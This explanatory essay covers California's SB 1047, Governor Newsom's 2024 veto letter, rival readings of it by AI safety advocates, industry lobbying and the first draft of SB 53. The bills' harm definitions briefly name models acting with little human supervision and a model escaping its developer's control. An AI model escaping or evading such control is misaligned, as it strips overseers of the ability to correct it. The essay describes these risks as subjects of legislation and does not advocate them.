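# How AI safety advocates read Newsom's veto of SB 1047 and rewrote their bills

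## SB 1047 and Governor Newsom's veto message

SB 1047 was a 2024 California bill that addressed the risk that the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models might help cause a catastrophe, such as an attack with a biological weapon or on a power grid. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, wrote it. Both houses of the legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Exactly a year later he signed Wiener's successor bill, SB 53, and New York later enacted its own law, the RAISE Act. Newsom had explained his veto of SB 1047 in a three-page letter, and the groups that had promoted the bill had to work out from it what kind of bill he would sign. They disagreed about how far to believe the reasons he gave.

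### What the bill required

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Three outside organisations formally sponsored the bill, which in California means that they helped him write and promote it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of a research non-profit; Encode Justice, a youth-led group; and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic policy. His office's announcement, *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, conceded that the bill would not address all of AI's risks but called it an indispensable step. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited researchers in machine learning, endorsed the bill in the announcement.

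The Senate passed an earlier version of the bill on 21 May 2024 by 32 votes to 1, according to LegiScan's *Votes* (2024). The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the copy sent to the governor, shows that the Assembly passed the final version on 28 August and the Senate on 29 August. CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), a public record of the hearings, lists fifteen minutes of discussion on the Assembly floor that week and two on the Senate floor.

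Elon Musk supported SB 1047, and more than 125 people from the entertainment industry signed a letter asking Newsom to approve it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*. Meta, OpenAI and several Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, opposed the bill. Opponents said it could stifle innovation.

Everything in the bill turned on what its drafters called a critical harm. They meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and also mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The same scale of loss counted if a model caused it while acting with little human supervision, in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. A last clause took in other harms of comparable gravity. The drafters left out harm from information that an ordinary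 person could reasonably find elsewhere. For a company developing a model above a certain size, the California Legislature set these main duties:

- Before training began, the developer had to protect the model against theft, misuse and tampering.
- It had to be able to shut the model down promptly.
- It had to write a safety framework, meaning an account of how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk (the bill's term was "safety and security protocol"), then follow it and publish a redacted copy.
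- Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and keep test records detailed enough for an outsider to repeat the tests.
- It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such a harm.
- From 2026 it had to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the auditor's report.
- A senior officer had to sign a yearly statement of compliance and send it to the Attorney General, the state's chief law officer.
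- The developer had to report a safety incident, such as the theft of a model, to the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of it.
- It could not silence or punish employees who told the state that a model was dangerous or that the company was breaking these rules.

The bill would also have required companies that rent out very large computing clusters to find out who a customer was and what the customer intended, once that customer was using enough machines to train a model of the size in question. It would have set up a nine-member state Board of Frontier Models ("frontier" models are the most capable general-purpose models of the day) and started planning for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups.

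SB 1047 measured a model's size by its training compute, the total number of elementary arithmetic operations that computers perform as they process data and repeatedly adjust the model's numerical parameters. A compute threshold limits a rule to models trained with more than a set number of operations. SB 1047 set the threshold at 10^26, a one followed by twenty-six zeros, and added a minimum cost of $100 million. A cluster that just met the bill's definition of a computing cluster, which began at 10^20 operations a second, would need about eleven and a half days at full capacity to reach the threshold. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, which mattered to the drafters because several of the duties began before then, when there was no model to test.

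People debating SB 1047 often confuse civil penalties with liability for harm. A civil penalty is money that a court orders a lawbreaker to pay the state, without a criminal conviction. Under SB 1047, the Attorney General would have had to sue for it, and the largest penalties were for violations that caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum was 10 per cent of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30 per cent after that, so a developer that spent $100 million on training compute would have faced at most $10 million the first time. Liability for harm is an obligation to pay for damage one has caused. The amount depends on the loss, which after a catastrophe could be far larger than the maximum penalty. Under the bill, the Attorney General could have sued for damages as well as the penalty.

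### The governor's letter

Newsom (2024) addressed his veto message to the members of the State Senate. His opening description of the bill closely follows a sentence in *SB 1047* (2024), the Senate Judiciary Committee's April analysis, but he wrote "large" models where the committee had written "powerful" ones. This may only be a staff member's paraphrase, but the first half of the letter is about the difference between large models and powerful ones.

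Newsom said the central question was whether regulation should depend on the cost and number of computations that go into a model, or whether the state should evaluate a system's "actual risks" regardless of either. He presented this as an open global discussion but took a side in the next paragraph, writing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models "may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". He also worried that such a law might curtail useful innovation.

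Newsom gave no example of a dangerous small model, and "may emerge" is a forecast. By itself, his objection is also a reason to regulate more models, which hardly any of the bill's opponents wanted. But the bill did have a real weakness here. The drafters had foreseen that the 10^26 threshold would go out of date, and they told a state agency to revise it every year from 2027. The agency had no power to lower the $100 million minimum, however, so it could never have covered a dangerous model built from scratch for less than that. Newsom's letter doesn't mention the yearly revision, even though he went straight on to call adaptability "critical".

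Newsom next objected that SB 1047 took no account of whether a system was deployed in "high-risk environments", made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He said the bill applied stringent standards "to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. That description is accurate, because the duties fell on whoever trained the model. A developer whose customers used its model only to summarise e-mail would still have had to write a safety framework.

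Whether Newsom's objection about deployment is a good one depends on the harm. If a bank uses a model to refuse loans or a hospital uses one to sort patients, a regulator can judge nearly all of the danger from the setting, and a small model there may do more damage than a big one elsewhere. SB 1047 addressed different harms. Somebody who wants help with a pathogen can ask a general-purpose chatbot, which is an ordinary deployment, and a thief who copies a model need not deploy it anywhere the state can see. A test based on deployment would therefore miss most of what worried Wiener and the bill's sponsors. Newsom had not held to such a test himself that season. AB 2013, one of the AI bills he had just signed, requires developers to post information about their training data, and that duty falls on the maker of a system rather than on the bank or hospital that uses it.

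Senator Scott Wiener thought the complaints contradicted each other. In his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, he summarised the veto message as a complaint that the bill "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". The jibe is fair, but the two complaints are consistent. If size is a poor guide to danger, a rule based on size will let some dangerous models through and burden some harmless ones, and Newsom objected to both errors. He owed the legislature a better guide, but "actual risks" only names what should be measured and offers no way to measure it before a model exists.

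After stating his objections, Newsom wrote, "I agree with the author" that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He wrote that safety protocols "must be adopted", that the state should put proactive guardrails in place, and that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable". He could have stopped at his objections if he had wanted the subject dropped. These additional statements gave the bill's supporters something to hold him to.

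Newsom then said he would not accept a law that did not draw on "an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and what they can do. He did not define the phrase, but it most naturally means a study of how quickly the abilities of AI models are growing and what dangers are likely to come with them. *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), released the same day, similarly refers to a "science-based trajectory analysis" of frontier models, their capabilities and "attendant risks". Neither document specifies what such a study would have to find before Newsom accepted a given rule.

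Wiener replied that leading AI researchers had helped to craft the bill and that any suggestion it lacked a basis in empirical evidence was "patently absurd". The record only partly supports him. In the bill's findings, the California Legislature declared only that future AI "may also have the potential" to create new threats, and cited no measurements. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a June hearing, opens with a public warning from current and former employees of frontier AI companies. Wiener's own office relied on a survey in which 73 per cent of AI researchers expressed "substantial" or "extreme" concern about AI falling into the hands of dangerous groups. Agreement among people so well placed to judge is some evidence of risk, but it is expert opinion, and Newsom was asking for a different kind of evidence.

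Newsom's demand for evidence is still hard to meet. When Wiener introduced the bill, his office described a model at the threshold as substantially more powerful than any system then in existence. Nobody can test a model before it is built, so evidence about it has to come from extrapolation, which is perhaps why Newsom's phrase includes the word "trajectory". Extrapolation leaves room for doubt about when to act. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), written for the successor bill, treats the veto as a response to this "evidence dilemma". It quotes an international scientific report led by Bengio, which says that early measures based on thin evidence may prove useless, while waiting for better evidence may leave society unprepared. SB 1047 would have eased the problem somewhat by requiring developers to test their models for dangerous abilities and record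 the results, a point Newsom did not address.

Newsom was more open to state regulation than many of the bill's opponents. He wrote "I disagree" in response to those who held that California had no role in regulating possible national security risks. He added that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress failed to act, provided that it was based on evidence and science. He cited the U.S. AI Safety Institute, a federal body that was drafting guidance on national security risks, as an example of such evidence-based work. SB 1047 already required developers to consider that institute's guidance, so Newsom's position on this point was closer to the bill than his letter suggests.

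He also pointed to his own record. His office counted 17 AI bills signed in the previous 30 days, most of them on matters such as deepfakes, the labelling of AI-generated content and the use of actors' digital likenesses. The closest to Wiener's subject was SB 896, which he signed on the day of the veto. It requires the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (OES) to analyse the threats that generative AI could pose to critical infrastructure, including threats of mass casualties, but puts no safety duty on the companies that build the models.

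### What Newsom left out

The only mechanism Newsom directly criticised in his veto message was the bill's selection of models by cost and computation, which meant that it applied regardless of how they were deployed. His press office chose a single passage of the letter to explain the veto to the public, the one on deployment. Newsom did not use the words "liability", "damages" or "shutdown", or mention the audits, the 72-hour reports or the protection of employees. He mentioned the Board of Frontier Models once, in his opening description of the bill, and did not object to it.

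The letter's silence on liability and the shutdown duty is poor evidence that Newsom would have signed those provisions, since a governor need not list everything he dislikes. But anyone who later removed them from a bill to satisfy him was not following an instruction in the letter. In its one sentence on enforcement, Newsom calls for clear and enforceable "severe consequences" for "bad actors", which is strong language for someone who wants weaker penalties. However, "bad actors" could mean careless developers or criminals who misuse their products, and the consequences could be fixed fines for breaking a rule or liability for damage after a disaster.

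The legislature could have overridden the veto with two-thirds of the votes in each house, which the Los Angeles Times judged would be unusual, but it did not. In his veto letter, Newsom promised to work with lawmakers, federal partners, technology experts, ethicists and academics on "the appropriate path forward, including legislation". The press release named three people he had asked to help the state develop guardrails: Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist and co-director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of the College of Computing, Data Science, and Society at the University of California, Berkeley. By December the three were co-leads of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, and *Update from the Co-Leads of the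 Joint California Policy Working Group* (2024) traced their assignment to the governor's announcement of 29 September. Wiener had said in his response to the veto that he looked forward to engaging with the group when the legislature met again, and that he would have welcomed the governor's objections while there was still time to amend the bill.

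## The view that the veto's stated reasons were a pretext

Many of SB 1047's supporters soon decided that Newsom had not meant what he wrote. Zvi Mowshowitz and Scott Alexander, bloggers widely read by people who worry about catastrophic risk from AI, argued this at length. Kelsey Piper, a journalist, and Michael Cohen, an AI researcher, said it briefly on social media. They thought Newsom had refused the bill for political reasons and was using his complaint about small models as a cover. If so, answering that complaint in a new bill would not be enough to win his signature.

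### The argument from the letter

Less than two weeks before the veto, Newsom discussed SB 1047 at Dreamforce, a technology conference in San Francisco. The Los Angeles Times reported that he remarked on the outsized public debate over the bill. He also warned of a chilling effect, which Mowshowitz took to mean an effect on small developers. Yet in the veto message he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which meant it left small developers alone. Mowshowitz could not see how one person could sincerely hold both views.

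The concern that the bill would hurt small firms can be only partly reconciled with the objection that it did not cover their models. In Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues' *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill* (2024), a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare, Dean Ball, a policy researcher who opposed the bill, says start-ups believe they need powerful models that anyone can download free. If the bill had made Meta stop releasing such models, it would have hurt small firms that it did not regulate. That explains why Newsom might have feared for small firms despite their exemption, but not why he would want their models covered.

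No known party to the dispute wanted the bill to cover small models. Alexander wrote that nobody wanted SB 1047 rejected for sparing them. Opponents had demanded guarantees that the bill would reach only companies able to bear the cost, and supporters had gladly given those guarantees. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm that campaigned loudly against the bill, complained in an August letter to Wiener that it would hinder innovation and investment. After the veto, Nancy Pelosi praised Newsom for helping small entrepreneurs and academics, rather than big technology companies, to dominate AI, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). She seems to have overlooked his complaint that the bill left their models out.

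Mowshowitz inferred from this that a lower threshold, or none, would have made a veto more likely, and he found nobody who would say otherwise. The view that the stated reasons were a pretext depends entirely on this inference.

Wiener had already complained that the governor's office did not share its objections while he could still amend the bill. Cohen added that Newsom could have started with rules for the largest models and widened them later. Cohen's point is stronger because a governor may stay quiet about a pending bill just to keep his options open, but one who wants a broad law gives up little by signing a narrow one first. The only answer to it is the claim in the veto letter that a narrow law would falsely reassure the public that the danger was under control. Accepting that answer means believing Newsom thought people would be safer with no such law than with a partial one.

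Newsom's other objection, about deployment, is harder to dismiss as a pretext. One of Alexander's sources read it generously, as a wish to regulate applications instead of models. If a company adapts OpenAI's model for legal work, for example, most of the responsibility would fall on that company. Alexander replied that if Meta released a model and al-Qaeda fine-tuned it (trained it further on its own data) to help with terrorism, a rule on users would have to bind al-Qaeda. Mowshowitz made the same argument about any model whose weights, the numbers that determine what it can do, are public. The developer cannot take the weights back or control how people use them, so the last chance to prevent misuse is before release.

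Even if this argument is right, it is weak evidence that Newsom was insincere, because people often sincerely hold mistaken views about regulation, and many people held this one. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, celebrated the veto in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* and said that regulating technology rather than applications is a fundamental mistake. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, told Ball on the podcast that regulation by use was the only potential future, and gave the example that lawyers must already check that the cases they cite to a judge exist. Mowshowitz called the objection about small models nonsense but the one about deployment merely wrong, and he conceded that honest confusion was among the possible explanations for the deployment objection.

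Some of the bill's critics read the letter in much the same way, and they lacked the disappointed supporters' obvious motive to think badly of the governor. Rozenshtein, who had written against SB 1047 with Ball in June, found the veto message "extremely puzzling" and recommended Mowshowitz's account of its incoherence, though he did not share Mowshowitz's views on AI safety. Techdirt's *Gavin Newsom Vetoes Terrible AI Bill 1047, But Brace For Something Worse* described the message as a public relations attempt by a governor who had signalled a veto for months and could simply have said that the bill was bad.

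### Lobbying for the veto

Teri Olle is the director of Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's three sponsors. In her statement for the group, *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024), she attributed the bill's failure to the "enduring power and influence of the deep pocketed tech industry", which she said wanted to keep its profit margins and a hands-off regime. She did not discuss the wording of the veto letter.

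Much of the pressure on Newsom is on record. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reported that Andreessen Horowitz set up a campaign website with a form letter for voters to send to their representatives. The start-up incubator Y Combinator lobbied too. According to Transformer's opinion piece *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, Andreessen Horowitz also hired Jason Kinney, a confidant of Newsom's, as a lobbyist. According to the news report *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024), opponents hired leading lobbying firms, some of them run by people with ties to the governor. The report also names the investor Ron Conway, a past supporter of both Newsom and Wiener, among those who fought the bill. Martin Casado, an Andreessen Horowitz partner and one of the bill's most forceful critics, later told Fortune (2024)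 that as a venture capitalist he clearly had a bias.

Members of Congress also opposed the bill, which is unusual for state legislation. Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Newsom in August that the bill had "very little public safety benefit" and asked him to veto it, according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024). Eight California Democrats made the same request in an open letter. The journalist Garrison Lovely reported in The Guardian that a partner at Andreessen Horowitz was the first to publish that letter, and that its top three signatories had together taken more than $4 million in political contributions from the industry.

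Well-connected people asked for a veto and Newsom issued one, but nobody has published evidence that he did so because they asked. The accounts become more speculative as they get closer to his motives. Transformer wrote that Conway "reportedly" lobbied hard and "seemingly" threatened to ruin Wiener's career. Alexander reasoned that Newsom owed Conway, who had given $200,000 to the campaign against recalling Newsom in 2021 and had rallied other technology figures to it. But Alexander admitted that he did not fully understand why Conway cared about SB 1047.

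The story about Pelosi is conjecture as well. People expected Wiener to run for her seat in Congress, perhaps against her daughter, and Lovely found that Pelosi's husband held between $16 million and $80 million in stocks and options in four large technology companies. Her spokesperson replied that she owns no stocks and has no part in such transactions. Catie Stewart, a consultant who used to work for Wiener, said that a politician who might run for president would be afraid to anger technology donors. Thad Kousser, a political scientist, made a similar but less damning point to KQED, San Francisco's public broadcaster, saying that a politician of Newsom's standing has to consider how people will judge him in five or ten years as well as today.

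Newsom had a motive for the veto that did not involve donors. California depends heavily on income tax from wealthy residents, and Kim-Mai Cutler, an investor active in San Francisco politics, thought he was unlikely to sign a bill opposed by the industry that causes the biggest swings in that revenue. Newsom himself had warned, in an interview with his close friend Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that signing "the wrong bills" over a few years could seriously damage the state's competitive position. In this milder version of the pretext view, Newsom feared for the industry, as he said publicly, but began his criticism of the bill with an objection that made him look tougher on AI.

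Alexander doubted that the AI industry had much to fear from the bill. On the first trading day after the veto, shares of Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet and Microsoft rose by about half a per cent on average, in line with the Nasdaq index, although prediction markets had given the bill a one-in-three chance of becoming law the day before. If investors had expected the bill to cripple the industry, its defeat should have raised those shares more than the index. This test does not directly cover private start-ups, but Alexander argued that harm to them would have affected Nvidia's share price, because Nvidia sells them chips.

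Newsom's spokesman, Bob Salladay, rejected "the friend-or-enemy framing" and pointed to the AI bills the governor had signed. Newsom's other decisions that season support both sides. Consumer Watchdog's *Newsom Touts Regulating Tech While Vetoing Bills Actually Regulating It* lists four more bills that he vetoed after opposition from TechNet, a trade group whose members include Google, Meta, Apple and Amazon. (The same article wrongly counts Anthropic, which judged SB 1047 good on balance, among the bill's opponents.) But he also signed AB 2013, the law on training data. Mowshowitz thought it could cause AI companies serious trouble by making them disclose whose copyrighted material they had used, and a governor who did whatever the industry wanted would probably have vetoed it.

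Newsom's choice of experts added to suspicion about his motives. Fei-Fei Li had publicly opposed SB 1047, and Andreessen Horowitz had invested in her start-up. Olle called it ironic to put outspoken opponents of the bill in charge of designing safeguards and doubted that "anything meaningful" would result. Li answered that it would be ironic to design them without the people building AI, and that if a start-up founder had a conflict of interest, so did the big companies that had long had the most influence.

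### What the bill's supporters proposed to do next

Anyone who believed that Newsom had yielded to power would naturally want more power of their own. Rob Wiblin, a host of the *80,000 Hours* podcast, asked whether people worried about existential risk should now join a "popular front". He had in mind one large bill combining SB 1047 with rules on disinformation, other harms that AI already causes, and the concerns of unions and actors.

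Alexander was tempted by an alliance with the left. He had assumed that the left would never accept one, partly because socialists suspected that people who warned of AI catastrophe were helping technology companies advertise their products. The fight over SB 1047 had weakened that suspicion. *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (2024), in the socialist magazine Jacobin, blamed the veto on industry pressure and said that it put everyone in danger. *Statement on Gov. Newsom's Veto of California's Landmark AI Safety Bill*, from Accountable Tech, a group that campaigns against the power of large technology companies, called the veto a "massive giveaway" to them. Alexander wanted to compare what each possible ally offered and take the better deal, without becoming a socialist.

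Other supporters considered bypassing the governor with a ballot measure, which Californians can use to put a proposed law directly to voters if they gather enough signatures. Daniel Eth, an AI governance researcher, responded to the veto by posting poll results on how people might vote. The bill's popularity made the idea plausible. A September poll, using wording that the AI Policy Institute and Ball had agreed on to be fair to both sides, found 62 per cent of Californians in favour and 25 per cent against. Mowshowitz, who accepted that most voters had thought little about the issue, begged people not to try a ballot measure, however bad the alternative. He also toyed with testing whether Newsom meant his stated objections by sending him a much stronger bill that covered everyone.

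The most modest proposal was to make the veto hurt Newsom politically. *SB 1047 was vetoed, but public commentary now can assist*, an appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many of the bill's supporters gathered, asked readers to post their disappointment on social media and tag the governor. More than 4,000 people had already called his office to ask him to sign. Alexander took a longer view, arguing that men like Conway had spent decades acquiring political influence, while the AI safety movement had barely begun.

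Dean Ball disagreed about both the letter and what to do. In *What Comes After SB 1047?* (2024), published the day after the veto, he concluded that Newsom did intend to regulate AI, citing the 17 AI bills the governor had signed and the letter's promises of further action. Ball suspected that Newsom had timed the veto for a San Francisco 49ers football game so that fewer people would notice, and he agreed on the podcast that the message contained many contradictions. But he thought Newsom had a point about the difficulty of choosing a threshold. OpenAI's o1 models, released in mid-September, led the field on benchmarks although they did not appear to be large enough for SB 1047 to cover them. They came out after the legislature had passed the bill, which might explain why an objection about size came so late, but Newsom never mentioned them.

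Ball thought that if Newsom sincerely wanted more regulation, a broad alliance was dangerous because it might succeed. He feared rules for every use of AI, with businesses having to fill in a form each time they tried something new. He cited an order of Newsom's that already required would-be state contractors to document how they used generative AI. He also thought the movement would lose what made it valuable. Encode Justice had recruited more than a hundred members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA to support SB 1047, and he wrote that some of them dismissed catastrophic risk and simply disliked AI. He warned against an "unholy alliance" with unions and campaigners against misinformation, and suggested that supporters split the bill into smaller parts.

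Mowshowitz agreed with Ball about the alliance but still believed the letter was a pretext. Alexander was not persuaded. He wrote that the bill's supporters had already weakened it considerably, and that the big companies had ignored the concessions and kept predicting ruin. He wanted Ball to show that some opponents who had refused this bill would accept a slightly weaker one.

### The prediction

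Piper made the clearest prediction, writing that Newsom would also veto a more comprehensive bill. More generally, if his stated reasons were a pretext, he would veto any bill on catastrophic risk that the AI industry fought, even one that answered the objections in his veto message. Signing such a bill over a campaign like the one against SB 1047 would prove the pretext view wrong. If he signed a bill that met his stated objections but that companies and investors had mostly stopped fighting, that would fit both the pretext view and the view that he had meant what he wrote. Mowshowitz allowed for an exception, since he thought that an AI accident or a much more capable model might change what was politically convenient for Newsom. The first real test came a year later, when SB 53 reached the governor's desk.

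## The view that the message set terms for a second bill

Senator Scott Wiener thought the veto message unfair but decided to use it. In a statement his office released on the day of the veto, he called the charge of missing evidence absurd, but wrote that he was glad the governor agreed that the risks were real and that California had a part in reducing them. He also claimed that the campaign, though lost, had pushed the big AI companies into saying in detail what protections they could offer.

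The next day Wiener went further. In Bloomberg's *Author of Vetoed California AI Bill Says Issue ‘Not Going Away’* (2024), he called Newsom's acknowledgement of catastrophic risk and his decision to consult experts "a big step forward". He would not say whether he would reintroduce the bill, so he seems to have interpreted the letter this way before deciding what to do next. He gave the same interpretation in a July 2025 speech in Sacramento, transcribed in Capitol Weekly's *Senator Scott Wiener* (2025). "But the governor didn't just veto it," he said. In his account, Newsom had accepted that the state needed to do something and had rejected only this particular bill.

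Supporters could act on this reading without believing Newsom was sincere. Even if his reasons were a pretext, he had written that safety protocols must be adopted and had chosen experts to advise him. If Wiener built a bill from those experts' recommendations, Newsom could veto it only by rejecting advice he had asked for. If Newsom had meant what he wrote, the same bill would give him what he wanted. In both cases, supporters had more to gain from holding him to his words than from proving he had not meant them.

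Teri Olle's actions fit this argument. She had blamed the veto on industry money and doubted that the governor's experts would produce anything of value, yet her group, Economic Security California Action, sponsored Wiener's next bill. In a press release from Encode AI (2025), the group formerly called Encode Justice, she praised that bill for including protections those experts had recommended. She could praise it for that reason and still believe that industry money had caused the veto.

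The argument depends on a second veto embarrassing Newsom more than the first had. But if he had invented his reasons for the first veto, he could invent others for the second, and the experts he chose might recommend very little.

### Advice from outside the campaign

Dean Ball, who had opposed SB 1047, thought it had failed partly because it tried to do too much. In *What Comes After SB 1047?* he observed that liability was the only major provision to have received much public debate. The requirement that computing companies check who their customers were, a large subject in itself, had hardly come up. He suggested that supporters work separately on audits of frontier models, whistleblower protections and transparency requirements for AI companies. He thought serious effort on any one of these would probably produce something sensible.

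Splitting the bill would allow its popular parts to pass even if the unpopular ones failed. But some parts depended on others. An auditor, for example, can do little without a safety framework to check the company against.

In *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, Kohler and Klaus (2024) wanted to keep more of SB 1047 than Ball did. They wrote for the California programme of the Carnegie Endowment, which takes no position on policy. Its president, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, was one of the three experts Newsom had just named. They recommended requiring a minimum of transparency and care while leaving companies free to experiment, which they called "trust but verify". They also thought the annual outside audits deserved more attention than they had received in 2024. Critics had objected that the field had no settled practices auditors could apply. Kohler and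 Klaus answered that independent assessment could help develop such practices and check whether companies' disclosures were accurate.

Kohler and Klaus's most useful point was that tort law, which lets people sue for harm that others cause them, already requires AI developers to take reasonable care. SB 1047 would mostly have spelled out what that duty involved, so they thought future debates should focus less on whether to impose liability and more on what counts as reasonable care. If they were right, Wiener could leave liability out of a new bill and the victims of a careless developer could still sue. But, as Kohler and Klaus acknowledged, he would be giving up the state's power to take a company to court for refusing to test an advanced model.

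Kohler and Klaus blamed some of the opposition on the bill's drafting. Early versions of SB 1047 included penalties for perjury and unfamiliar legal language that alarmed people who release their models publicly. They also asked opponents to say plainly how severe, likely and imminent they thought the harms were, and supporters to say how far they were willing to burden AI development to prevent them.

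Wiener had publicly tried to answer part of that. KQED quoted him as saying that people were already trying to cause the harms the bill addressed, such as shutting down an electric grid or building a chemical weapon, and that the question was whether large AI models would make this easier. He was right that such people exist, but evidence was still needed on how much a model would help them.

### What Wiener and Encode said they had learned

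Wiener gave his fullest account on a podcast three weeks after Newsom signed SB 53 (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, *Scaling Laws*, 2025). He described SB 1047 as a liability law, under which a company that skipped safety testing would be legally exposed if something went wrong. "That didn't fly," he said, so he had made SB 53 mainly a transparency law.

Wiener learned this from the fight over SB 1047, not from the veto message, in which Newsom did not mention liability. He recalled that opponents had described a far bigger bill than the one he had written, and that supporters had read their own hopes into it. The experience was painful, and he lost some of his backers.

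Sneha Revanur, the founder of Encode, drew a similar lesson in an interview with 80,000 Hours. SB 1047 had not really proposed strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it was careful, but she thought the word "liability" was itself politically toxic. Like Wiener, she was describing how opponents had reacted.

Kevin Frazier, one of the podcast's hosts, told Wiener that critics had accused him of writing SB 1047 in secret with one side of the debate. Wiener rejected this. He said he had published an outline in 2023, about six months before the bill, and texted the link to venture capitalists and senior technology people, including some he expected to dislike it. Hardly anyone replied. He then sent a draft to several people who later opposed the bill, and some of them told him it looked reasonable.

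If that is accurate, wider consultation would probably not have saved SB 1047, since people who replied favorably in private were not committed to supporting it. But Newsom's experts would publish their conclusions under their own names. Wiener counted two of the three as opponents of SB 1047 and one as more sympathetic, so other opponents would find it harder to dismiss their recommendations.

Revanur's main lesson was about which measures to seek first. She said Encode looks for a safety practice that a few AI companies already follow voluntarily, then tries to make it law for the whole industry. She acknowledged that SB 1047 may have made matters worse by asking for too much too soon. Her colleague Nathan Calvin, in *Why is the question no longer whether government regulates AI but how?*, named transparency, whistleblower protection and incident reporting as measures that improve safety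 "without meaningfully increasing restriction". At the time of the veto, Calvin worked for another of the bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, and called Newsom's decision a dangerous gamble. He later said he was grateful to critics like Ball for asking how a government might abuse its powers.

Laws of this kind are easier to pass partly because they change less. Revanur conceded that many companies wrote safety plans before California required them to. She thought the greater benefit was that state governments would build the staff and knowledge to act quickly if the federal government did not. Her concession leaves out another benefit, which is that companies cannot drop an inconvenient practice as easily once the law requires it.

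Revanur also argued that the defeat had been useful. Zershaaneh Qureshi, who interviewed her in May 2026, summarized the claim by writing in a heading that SB 1047 had to fail so that SB 53 could succeed. During the interview, Qureshi objected that SB 53 was a weaker bill and that it passed after new models able to reason through problems had made people more worried about AI. Revanur called this fair, but said that the first campaign had built a coalition, made legislators familiar with the subject and led Newsom to convene his experts.

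Her claim about the experts is the best supported, because Newsom announced their role when he announced the veto. Her other claims are plausible but hard to test, and after a year on a losing campaign she had a motive to see it as worthwhile. She and Wiener were also looking back after a success, when a strategy tends to look more deliberate than it was. The bill Wiener introduced in early 2025 is better evidence of what he had concluded by then.

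### The first version of SB 53

Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025 and amended it on 27 February, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The February text contained only two parts of SB 1047: whistleblower protections and the public computing cluster, CalCompute. Wiener told Frazier and colleagues that he had picked the least controversial parts and had said at the time that he would consider adding others once the governor's experts reported. Encode and Economic Security California Action remained sponsors, while the Secure AI Project, another advocacy group, replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund.

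The whistleblower provisions filled a gap. California already protected employees who report that their employer is breaking the law, but very few laws governed AI development, so an employee might discover something dangerous that was legal. The sponsors added that AI companies often have their staff sign broad agreements not to disclose or criticise what they see at work.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 8 April, describes the bill's whistleblower protections. A developer could not silence or punish an employee who had reasonable cause to believe that its activities posed a "critical risk", or that it had made misleading statements about how it managed such a risk. The employee could report the matter to the Attorney General, federal authorities or a colleague with the power to investigate.

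A critical risk meant a foreseeable and material risk of death or serious injury to more than 100 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack; a model acting with little human involvement in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it; or a model escaping the control of its developer or user. SB 1047 had set a lower damage threshold of $500 million and had not listed escape from control separately.

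Developers would also have had to run an anonymous channel for reports inside the company, update the employee who made a report every month on their response, and inform their directors at least once a quarter. The sponsors said that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Microsoft already had internal processes for such reports, so this requirement was an early use of the method Revanur later described. In court, the employee would have needed to show only that the report had contributed to the punishment. The company would then have had to prove, to a high standard, that it would have acted the same way without the report.

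Legislators changed SB 53 again late in the session. The San Francisco Public Press article *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* is scathing about the result. When the newspaper asked Wiener to explain the late amendments, he said he could not recall the details.

All these duties applied only to developers that had trained a model with at least $100 million worth of computing power. Wiener had therefore kept the kind of cost-based test that Newsom had criticised, but the criticism had less force here because a rule against punishing employees does not make it harder to offer a model for basic uses.

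CalCompute addressed a different problem, the concentration of computing power in a few companies. According to Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, the idea came from Economic Security California Action rather than from the AI safety groups. The Judiciary Committee's analysis cites Washington Post figures that Meta aimed to acquire 350,000 specialised chips, while Stanford's language-processing group had 68. It also quotes Fei-Fei Li, one of the governor's experts, on how far the public sector had fallen behind.

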